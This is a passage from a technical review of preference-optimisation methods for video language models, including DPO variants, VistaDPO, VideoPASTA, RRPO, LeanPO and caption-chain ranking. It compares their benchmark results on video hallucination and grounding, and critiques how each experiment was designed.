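| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | none | 36.9 | 59.4 | 78.5 | 35.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DPO | 43.6 | 64.3 | 80.0 | 36.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | PaMi-VDPO | 38.5 | 66.4 | 76.2 | 36.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MixDPO | 45.2 | 64.4 | 80.0 | 37.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 57.8 | 70.1 | 82.7 | 38.2 | 54.1 |
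| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 63.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 39.8 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PaMi-VDPO | 47.5 | 68.3 | 83.0 | 38.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MixDPO | 66.2 | 72.5 | 90.5 | 39.3 | 55.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | none | 53.8 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 26.5 | 54.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | DPO | 72.0 | 73.5 | 83.5 | 25.5 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3-9B | PaMi-VDPO | 54.5 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 30.7 | 50.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | MixDPO | 74.0 | 73.7 | 88.8 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

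On the four outside tests, PaMi-VDPO did better than the untrained model in seven of twelve comparisons and worse in five. Compared with DPO on answer pairs, it did better in two, the same in two and worse in eight. On EventHallusion, it improved only the smallest model, where it also beat both other methods. *EventHallusion* (2024) explains that some of the test's questions name a common event that the clip does not show. Answering "no" more often would therefore help there too.

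The repetition was not a fair test of the full method. It used only two altered clips per example, one cropped and one shuffled, and left out other clips from the same video, which had worked best for Ding and colleagues. The training clips were also very short, and a three-second clip sampled at two frames per second has only about six frames. If the question is which action the clip shows, the action may still be recognisable after cropping or shuffling. Both altered clips would then be false rejections, and weighting them differently would not help.

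That could explain why PaMi-VDPO brought little improvement, but not why Qwen2.5-VL-7B got much worse on the CounterVid questions. The drop was largest in free-form answers, where accuracy fell from 70.3% to 42.2% for event order and from 55.1% to 32.9% for actions. Multiple-choice and yes/no accuracy on actions fell by about four points each. Training with real clips as the chosen ones gave almost the same results, so the synthetic clips were not the cause. One possible cause is likelihood displacement. The loss rewards the model for making a true answer less likely with an altered clip, and without an anchor or answer pairs, the answer may also become less likely with the original clip. Measuring the probabilities of true answers with the original clips during training would show whether this happened.

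On the CounterVid questions, DPO on answer pairs alone achieved 73% to 90% of MixDPO's gain over the untrained model, across three models. A larger model, InternVL3-14B, scored 56.9% before training, 77.4% after DPO and 78.0% after MixDPO. DPO on answer pairs alone can therefore teach a model to tell apart clips that begin with the same frame, at least when the wording of the answers does not reveal the label.

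Adding clip comparisons helped most with the order of events. Qwen2.5-VL-7B put a list of actions in the right order 16.5% of the time before training, 37.1% after DPO and 43.8% after MixDPO. On VidHalluc, MixDPO scored 2.7 points higher than DPO with this model and 5.3 points higher with InternVL3-9B. On the other three external tests, the differences ranged from −0.6 to +1.6 points. Clip comparisons make up 70% of the MixDPO training mixture, so if the DPO run used only the answer pairs in that mixture, it also had less than a third as many training pairs.

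The results also depend on β. MixDPO's average on the CounterVid questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 68.0 with β at 0.5 and 63.8 with β at 1.0. That 4.2-point difference is larger than the 2.3 points between MixDPO and DPO at the usual setting of 0.7.

Poppi and colleagues had ten people check each of 300 held-out examples. The checkers judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 6.8% ambiguous and 5.4% wrong. For the clip pairs, however, they were instructed to judge the answer only against the chosen clip. An answer that also fitted the rejected clip would have passed, so the check does not measure how often false rejection occurs in the new data.

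## Other video trials: better answer pairs and preferences at several levels

PaMi-VDPO keeps the answer fixed and varies the clip, but it scored only 2.6 points higher than DPO on VideoHallucer, and it usually did worse than DPO when Poppi and colleagues repeated it. Perhaps better answer pairs would work as well as varying the video. Of four relevant methods from 2025, VistaDPO compares clips as well as answers and reports much larger gains than PaMi-VDPO, while the other three compare only answers.

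### Comparing clips, moments and objects

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VistaDPO*, collected 7,200 questions about 3,878 videos from the validation sets of 14 existing datasets. Each question has one correct answer and two wrong ones. The first wrong answer is about the clip but contains an error, such as the wrong order of events, and the second is unrelated to the clip. Doctoral students marked when and where the relevant objects appear. Two students annotated each video independently, and Huang and colleagues discarded the samples on which the two students disagreed.

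The loss has five terms:

- **Whole answers.** The model learns to prefer the correct answer to both wrong ones, with a weight of 0.7 on the related one and 0.3 on the unrelated one.
- **Whole videos.** The original competes with a random video from the same training batch.
- **Time segments.** The part of the video that the question is about competes with another part.
- **Objects.** An important frame competes with a copy in which a mask hides the relevant object.
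- **Words.** A penalty borrowed from a text-only method controls how far the model's word predictions move away from the reference model's.

The clip comparisons may not be purely visual. Huang and colleagues list only the chosen answer among the inputs to these terms, but their printed formula pairs the chosen answer with the original clip and the rejected answer with the other clip. If training followed that formula, the answer changed along with the video, and a text-only preference could lower the loss, as in ordinary DPO. If the formula is a misprint and only the chosen answer was used, the comparison is the same as mDPO's.

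### How much the video comparison adds

Huang and colleagues trained two video models with seven billion parameters. On VideoHallucer, Video-LLaVA's overall score rose from 17.8 to 54.3 and PLLaVA's from 38.1 to 57.8. DPO on the LLaVA-Hound pairs gave 29.5 and 36.2. Those pairs are different data, so the ablation on Video-LLaVA is more informative. In this table, each of the last three rows adds something to the row above it:

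| Training | Basic questions | Hallucinated questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| DPO, LLaVA-Hound pairs | 83.4 | 43.0 | 29.5 |
| DPO, new pairs | 95.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| New pairs, two kinds of wrong answer | 95.8 | 52.3 | 39.8 |
| + whole videos | 97.2 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| + time segments | 97.6 | 61.5 | 49.4 |
| + objects and words | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 |

Ordinary DPO on the new answer pairs produced 56% of the full gain in overall score. The whole-video term added another 6.8 points. Accuracy on the basic questions also rose slightly, so the gain did not come only from answering "no" more often. That shift may explain much of PaMi-VDPO's gain.

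However, the overall scores do not fit the other two columns. In the last row, the model got 1.8% of the basic questions and 35.6% of the hallucinated ones wrong. At most 37.4% of the pairs can contain an error, so the overall score should be at least 62.6, not 54.3. The other four models trained on the new data have the same problem, while PLLaVA's scores are consistent. Different ways of averaging might explain the discrepancy. On the hallucinated questions alone, the models rank in the same order, and an even larger share of the gain comes from the answer pairs. DPO on the new pairs achieved 69% of the full gain, and the whole-video term added 7.8 points.

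The size of that addition is surprising, because random images and unrelated clips did little in earlier trials. The printed formula may explain it. If the whole-video term also includes the rejected answer, it adds to the training signal from the answer pairs, and some of the 6.8 points would come from that extra signal.

Huang and colleagues also tried other kinds of rejected videos. They report 67.2% for reversed clips, 54.3% for random ones and 50.2% for black ones, and conclude that disturbing the order of events teaches the model more. But the main model also scores 54.3 on VideoHallucer and 67.2 on the yes/no questions in EventHallusion, so the comparison may mix results from two tests. Ding and colleagues found that reversed clips improved the VideoHallucer score by only one point.

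On EventHallusion, Video-LLaVA improved most on questions that suggest an event missing from the clip, from 41.2% to 95.1%. The test scores free descriptions only for its other two groups of clips, and these improved much less, from 7.6% to 12.1%. Video-LLaVA also did better on MSVD, MSR-VTT and ActivityNet questions, but the training data include samples from the validation sets of all three, so those gains may partly reflect familiarity with the datasets.

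### Rejected answers from damaged clips

The three methods that train only on answers use the same clip for both answers in a preference pair, but they alter the clip earlier, when they produce the rejected answer.

*VideoPASTA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) started with 3,000 ActivityNet videos. A large multimodal model, InternVL2.5-38B, wrote ten questions about each. The model being trained wrote the chosen answers from densely sampled frames and the rejected answers from sparse frames, with instructions to make a particular kind of mistake in each rejected answer. A rejected answer might describe a hidden object as fully visible (a spatial mistake), merge two successive actions (temporal), or treat a returning car as a new one (cross-frame). Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, then compared the answers as text and discarded unclear pairs, leaving 7,020 of 90,000. This filter could detect a contradiction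 between two answers but could not check the chosen answer against the video.

Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, build preference pairs from the model's own mistakes. They mask 25% to 50% of each frame, shuffle the frames, and ask the model a question from an existing dataset. If its answer is wrong, that answer becomes the rejected one and the dataset's answer becomes the chosen one. For long answers, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the correct answer to include the mistake, so that the two have the same structure. This produced 21,000 to 25,000 pairs for each model.

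*LEANPO* also improves the chosen answer. The model receives the correct answer as a hint, writes its own answer, and then revises it using the same hint. The model writes the rejected answer from an altered clip, without a hint. Wang and colleagues do not use the dataset's answers directly because the model assigns them a low average likelihood. One weakness is that the chosen answers may be recognisably more detailed than the rejected ones, because the revision prompt asks for a richer answer.

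Damaging the clip seems to matter a good deal. Sarkar and Etemad compared several ways of producing the rejected answers for VideoChat2. The average covers four benchmarks, including VideoHallucer:

| Clip behind the rejected answer | VideoHallucer | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 23.1 | – |
| Intact | 16.0 | −3.5 |
| Shuffled | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Masked | 26.2 | +2.0 |
| Masked and shuffled | 32.9 | +4.1 |

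A wrong answer to a masked clip is often a guess about something the mask hides. If the mask covers a worktop, the model may answer "marble" because marble is a likely material. Training against such guesses could make the model rely more on the clip. Wrong answers to intact clips are less useful if many of them come from ambiguous questions or faulty reference answers. That is likely for VideoChat2 because much of this material was already in its instruction-tuning data.

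VideoPASTA shows a similar pattern. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average gain over seven benchmarks was 1.0 point when the rejected answers came from sparse frames, but only 0.2 when both answers came from equally dense frames. Neither result proves that the model learned to use the video, because it could have learned from the text alone that the more predictable answer is usually wrong. Running DPO on the same pairs without the clips would show how much of the gain depends on the video.

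### Gains from the pairs and gains from the loss

VideoPASTA gives the clearest evidence that better pairs can improve DPO, because its training loss is a form of DPO on answers. Kulkarni and Fazli also trained the same four models on the LLaVA-Hound pairs and on pairs from temporal preference optimisation (TPO), an earlier method that concentrates on events in long videos. These are average changes over seven tests of general video understanding, in points:

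| Base model | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | LLaVA-Hound pairs | TPO pairs | VideoPASTA pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | +0.3 | −2.0 | +1.2 | +2.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.1 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +2.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | +0.2 | −1.7 | +1.2 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.4 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone achieved little, so the contrast with the rejected answers was important. The planned mistakes may not be the only reason for the improvement. The larger model's questions evidently contributed a lot, because InternVL2.5's average gain fell from 3.9 to 0.7 points when it wrote its own questions as well as its own answers. When Qwen2.5-VL wrote the answers for InternVL2.5, the gain was still 2.2 points, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the model's own writing style.

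Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL separately on spatial, temporal and cross-frame mistakes. Training on spatial mistakes raised its accuracy on spatial questions in Video-MME by 11.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for temporal mistakes. This suggests that the content of the mistakes matters, since the same model and procedure produced all three kinds. But accuracy on temporal questions rose by similar amounts with temporal mistakes (9.0 points) and cross-frame mistakes (8.3 points).

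Sarkar and Etemad change the loss as well. Their method, refined regularised preference optimisation (RRPO), rewards only the phrases that differ between the two answers and adds a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. For differing phrases i = 1 to N, the loss is

L = −log σ( Σᵢ [ r(chosen phraseᵢ) − r(rejected phraseᵢ) ] ) + α · D,

where r is the implicit reward of a phrase. D adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the two models' predictions at each word of the chosen answer. (The printed formula has the opposite sign in front of the penalty, presumably by mistake.)

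Suppose the chosen answer is "She puts it on a wooden surface and washes her hands" and the rejected one has "marble" instead of "wooden". The answers are identical before that word, so the rewards for that part cancel in DPO as well. The words after it are also the same, but they follow different text, so DPO still compares their probabilities. RRPO ignores them and compares only "wooden" with "marble". A preference for a certain tone or length therefore has much less effect on the loss, but the model can still lower the loss by preferring "wooden" because kitchen surfaces are usually wooden.

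| Model | Training | VideoHallucer | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | none | 23.1 | 44.0 |
| VideoChat2 | DPO | 22.1 | 45.7 |
| VideoChat2 | RRPO | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| LLaVA-Video | none | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-Video | DPO | 53.3 | 51.9 |
| LLaVA-Video | RRPO | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| LongVU | none | 39.2 | 53.7 |
| LongVU | DPO | 40.9 | 54.3 |
| LongVU | RRPO | 44.0 | 56.5 |

RRPO did better than DPO on VideoHallucer with all three models. On TVBench, which tests detailed understanding of time, RRPO was clearly ahead only with LongVU.

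Most of RRPO's advantage over DPO seems to come from the penalty. Across four benchmarks, LongVU gained an average of 0.7 points with DPO and 2.5 with RRPO. It gained 1.7 with the penalty alone and 0.6 with the phrase-level reward alone. On VideoHallucer, the phrase-level reward alone left the score at 39.1, about where it started. Rewarding only the differing phrases should have helped more if style had been the main obstacle, but the pairs already had matching structures, so there was less difference in style to remove.

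The penalty kept the model much closer to its starting point, with a divergence of about 1 after training, compared with 20 for DPO. Sarkar and Etemad also derive a smaller upper limit on the size of RRPO's updates, because the phrases contain fewer words than the full answers. This makes large updates less likely but does not guarantee that every update is smaller.

LeanPO replaces the implicit reward with an answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, to avoid likelihood displacement. An answer of four tokens with a log-probability of −12 averages −3, while one of ten tokens with −20 averages −2 and so has the higher reward. The method also softens some of the preference labels in case they are wrong. These are results for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, where DREAM-1K tests detailed descriptions:

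| Training | Pairs | Video-MME | DREAM-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | LLaVA-Hound | 41.4 | 19.0 |
| DPO | LeanPO | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| SimPO | LeanPO | 42.6 | 26.1 |
| LeanPO | LeanPO | 43.6 | 26.5 |

With the new pairs, ordinary DPO achieved three quarters of LeanPO's gain on Video-MME and almost all of its gain on DREAM-1K. SimPO, a text-only method that also rewards average likelihood, scored almost the same as DPO. Most of the improvement on these two tests therefore came from the pairs, and changing the reward made little difference. LeanPO's one-point lead over SimPO on Video-MME came from letting the model revise its chosen answers and from softening the labels.

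The gains were smaller for stronger models. On Video-MME, LLaVA-Video went from 59.4 to 59.9 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 58.9 to 61.7. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 59.8 after DPO on the LLaVA-Hound pairs, but the two training methods differ in both data and loss.

### Tests of whether the models use the video

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing whether training makes the answers depend more on the clip. They masked parts of the clips in VideoHallucer and measured how much the answers' log-likelihood changed on average. The change was 1.86 for the original Video-LLaVA, 1.26 after DPO on the LLaVA-Hound pairs and 3.85 after VistaDPO. DPO therefore made the model less sensitive to the masking, as expected from the claim about wording, while VistaDPO made it more sensitive.

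VistaDPO trains on frames with masked objects, so part of its result may come from training on the same kind of damage that the test uses. Without the object term, the change was still 2.42, more than in the original model. The test does not include ordinary DPO on the new answer pairs, so it cannot separate the effect of comparing clips from the effect of better answers.

In another test, Huang and colleagues reversed the clips behind VideoHallucer's questions about time and adjusted the correct answers. A model that ignores frame order would repeat its old answer, which would be wrong whenever the reversal changed the correct one. The original model and the one trained on LLaVA-Hound pairs lost a lot of accuracy, while VistaDPO lost little. This is good evidence that the VistaDPO model uses the order of events, although the test again lacked a DPO model trained on the same answers.

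For VideoPASTA, Kulkarni and Fazli used GPT-4o to write unanswerable questions about 100 videos. Qwen2.5-VL declined 38.4% of the spatial questions before training and 46.8% afterwards. The share rose from 35.2% to 49.7% for temporal questions, but only from 31.8% to 33.1% for questions that connect distant parts of a video. Training could also have raised these figures by making the model refuse more questions of any kind, and the test has no answerable questions to check for this. The uneven gains are some evidence against a uniform increase in refusals. After training, the model still answered at least half of the unanswerable questions of each type.

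Sarkar and Etemad varied the number of frames that LLaVA-Video receives. On LongVideoBench, going from 64 to 128 frames raised the RRPO-trained model's score by 1.2 points and the original model's by 0.2. But from 32 to 128 frames, the gains were 2.4 and 1.9 points, so the trained model does not clearly benefit more from extra frames. The evidence for LeanPO is benchmark scores and a few examples, which do not isolate the model's use of the video.

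### Ranking captions with more and more errors

A pair of answers shows which one is better, but not how wrong the rejected one is. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) therefore train on a series of captions for the same clip. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a detailed caption from the video and existing human captions, then adds one error at a time, keeping the earlier ones. In the container example, the second caption might replace "wooden" with "marble", and the third also turn the cook into a waiter.

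The captions keep roughly the same length and structure, and each is less accurate than the one before. Blume and colleagues chose the type of error at random from a list, because Claude otherwise focused on objects and their attributes. They made about 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections, PE-Video and MSR-VTT.

The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. For captions y₁ to yₙ, from best to worst,

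P(y₁ > y₂ > … > yₙ) = Πₖ [ exp r(yₖ) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp r(yⱼ) ].

The model first picks the best caption from all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With three captions, the implicit rewards are all zero at the start of training, so each of the six possible orders has a probability of one sixth and the loss is log 6, or 1.79. If the rewards become 1, 0 and −1, the correct order has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. The partition function cancels because all the captions belong to the same clip.

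Blume and colleagues compared this with ordinary DPO on the first two captions of each chain, and with multi-preference optimisation (MPO), which treats the first caption as the winner and all the others as losers. They trained PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Claude rated the captions from 1 to 10 against a reference caption. These are the results on PE-Video, where relevance means accuracy without invented details:

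| Training | PerceptionLM: relevance | PerceptionLM: event order | Qwen2.5-VL: relevance | Qwen2.5-VL: event order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.72 | 5.82 | 6.74 | 6.63 |
| fine-tuning | 6.35 | 6.07 | 7.31 | 7.64 |
| DPO | 7.57 | 7.78 | 7.33 | 7.60 |
| MPO | 7.57 | 7.80 | 7.35 | 7.66 |
| Ranking | 7.67 | 7.93 | 7.46 | 7.75 |

Ranking scored highest with both models, but its lead over DPO was small. For PerceptionLM, DPO raised the relevance score by 0.85, and ranking's score was only 0.10 higher than DPO's. Claude, the judge, also wrote the training captions, so it may favour captions like its own. Relevance scores from a second judge, GPT-OSS-20B, correlated with Claude's at 0.72.

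On 100 videos, people preferred outputs from the model trained with the ranking loss to those from DPO in 56% of comparisons, and to those from MPO in 53%. Both results could be due to chance. When DPO was trained on ordinary injected errors instead of the caption chains, people preferred the ranking model's outputs in 61% of comparisons. The caption chains may therefore matter at least as much as the ranking loss.

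Results on other tests were mixed. On VDC, which asks questions about the generated captions, PerceptionLM's accuracy was 44.5% with ranking and 43.6% with DPO, while the choice of method made no difference for Qwen. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions with long answers, PerceptionLM scored 64.4% with either method, and Qwen scored 83.2% with ranking and 82.6% with DPO.

Blume and colleagues also used chains of simple captions to make multiple-choice questions with answers of decreasing quality, and yes/no questions with increasingly false premises, which the model should answer "no" with increasing confidence. Training PerceptionLM on the caption chains and both kinds of question raised its accuracy at matching captions to clips from 43.3% to 64.9%. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format.

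The chains remove most differences in style, but not differences in plausibility. If Claude's errors make a caption less plausible, a model could rank the captions without using the video. Training or testing the ranking model with a different clip would show how much it relies on such cues.

### Whether the vision encoder has to be trained

Blume and colleagues note that earlier work usually froze the vision encoder during preference training and changed only the language model. They repeated three kinds of training on Qwen2.5-VL with the encoder frozen and with it trainable:

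| Training | Encoder | Relevance | Descriptiveness | Event order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | frozen | 7.31 | 7.24 | 7.64 |
| fine-tuning | trained | 7.34 | 7.25 | 7.62 |
| DPO | frozen | 7.33 | 7.23 | 7.61 |
| DPO | trained | 7.35 | 7.25 | 7.60 |
| Ranking | frozen | 7.34 | 7.25 | 7.64 |
| Ranking | trained | 7.46 | 7.40 | 7.75 |

With a frozen encoder, ranking did no better than fine-tuning on the best captions. Its advantage appeared only when the encoder could change too.

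The gain from training the encoder matters for the claim that DPO only changes which words a model prefers. The language model can learn a text-only preference without any information about the clip, so if ranking had taught only wording, training the encoder should have made little difference. A trainable encoder can learn to produce more distinct vectors for wood and marble, which the language model can then tell apart. Extra trainable parameters alone do not explain the gain, because fine-tuning and DPO had them too and hardly improved.

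The result is evidence that ranking does not work through the language model alone. It doesn't show this for ordinary DPO, which scored almost the same whether or not the encoder was trained. Perhaps one comparison per clip gives the encoder too little to learn from. The gains from training the encoder were only 0.11 to 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, for one model and one collection of videos. Repeated training runs and tests that swap the clips would make the conclusion more secure.

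At least two of the methods above raised video models' benchmark scores without training the encoder. Sarkar and Etemad trained only small added layers in the language model, and the *LEANPO* experiments froze both the encoder and the connecting layer. Grounding could also improve with a frozen encoder, since the language model may learn to use more of the information it already receives. The long geometry runs by Ye and colleagues showed that training the encoder doesn't guarantee better perception.

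The following table compares the five trials.

| Trial | What differs within a training comparison | What stays the same | Can it separate better grounding from better wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VistaDPO, Huang and colleagues | answers, whole clips, time segments, masked objects | question | Partly. Masked and reversed clips test the use of video, but without a DPO model trained on the same answers. |
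| VideoPASTA, Kulkarni and Fazli | answers with planned mistakes | clip, question | No. The refusal test has no answerable questions. |
| RRPO, Sarkar and Etemad | phrases with the mistakes | clip, question, most of the wording in long answers | Only in part. It limits the effect of style, but a preference for plausible content can remain. |
| LeanPO, Wang and colleagues | answers written with and without a hint | clip, question | No. The chosen answers may also be richer in detail. |
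| Caption chains, Blume and colleagues | number of errors in the caption | clip, approximate length and structure | Partly. The encoder test suggests visual learning, but no test changes the clip. |
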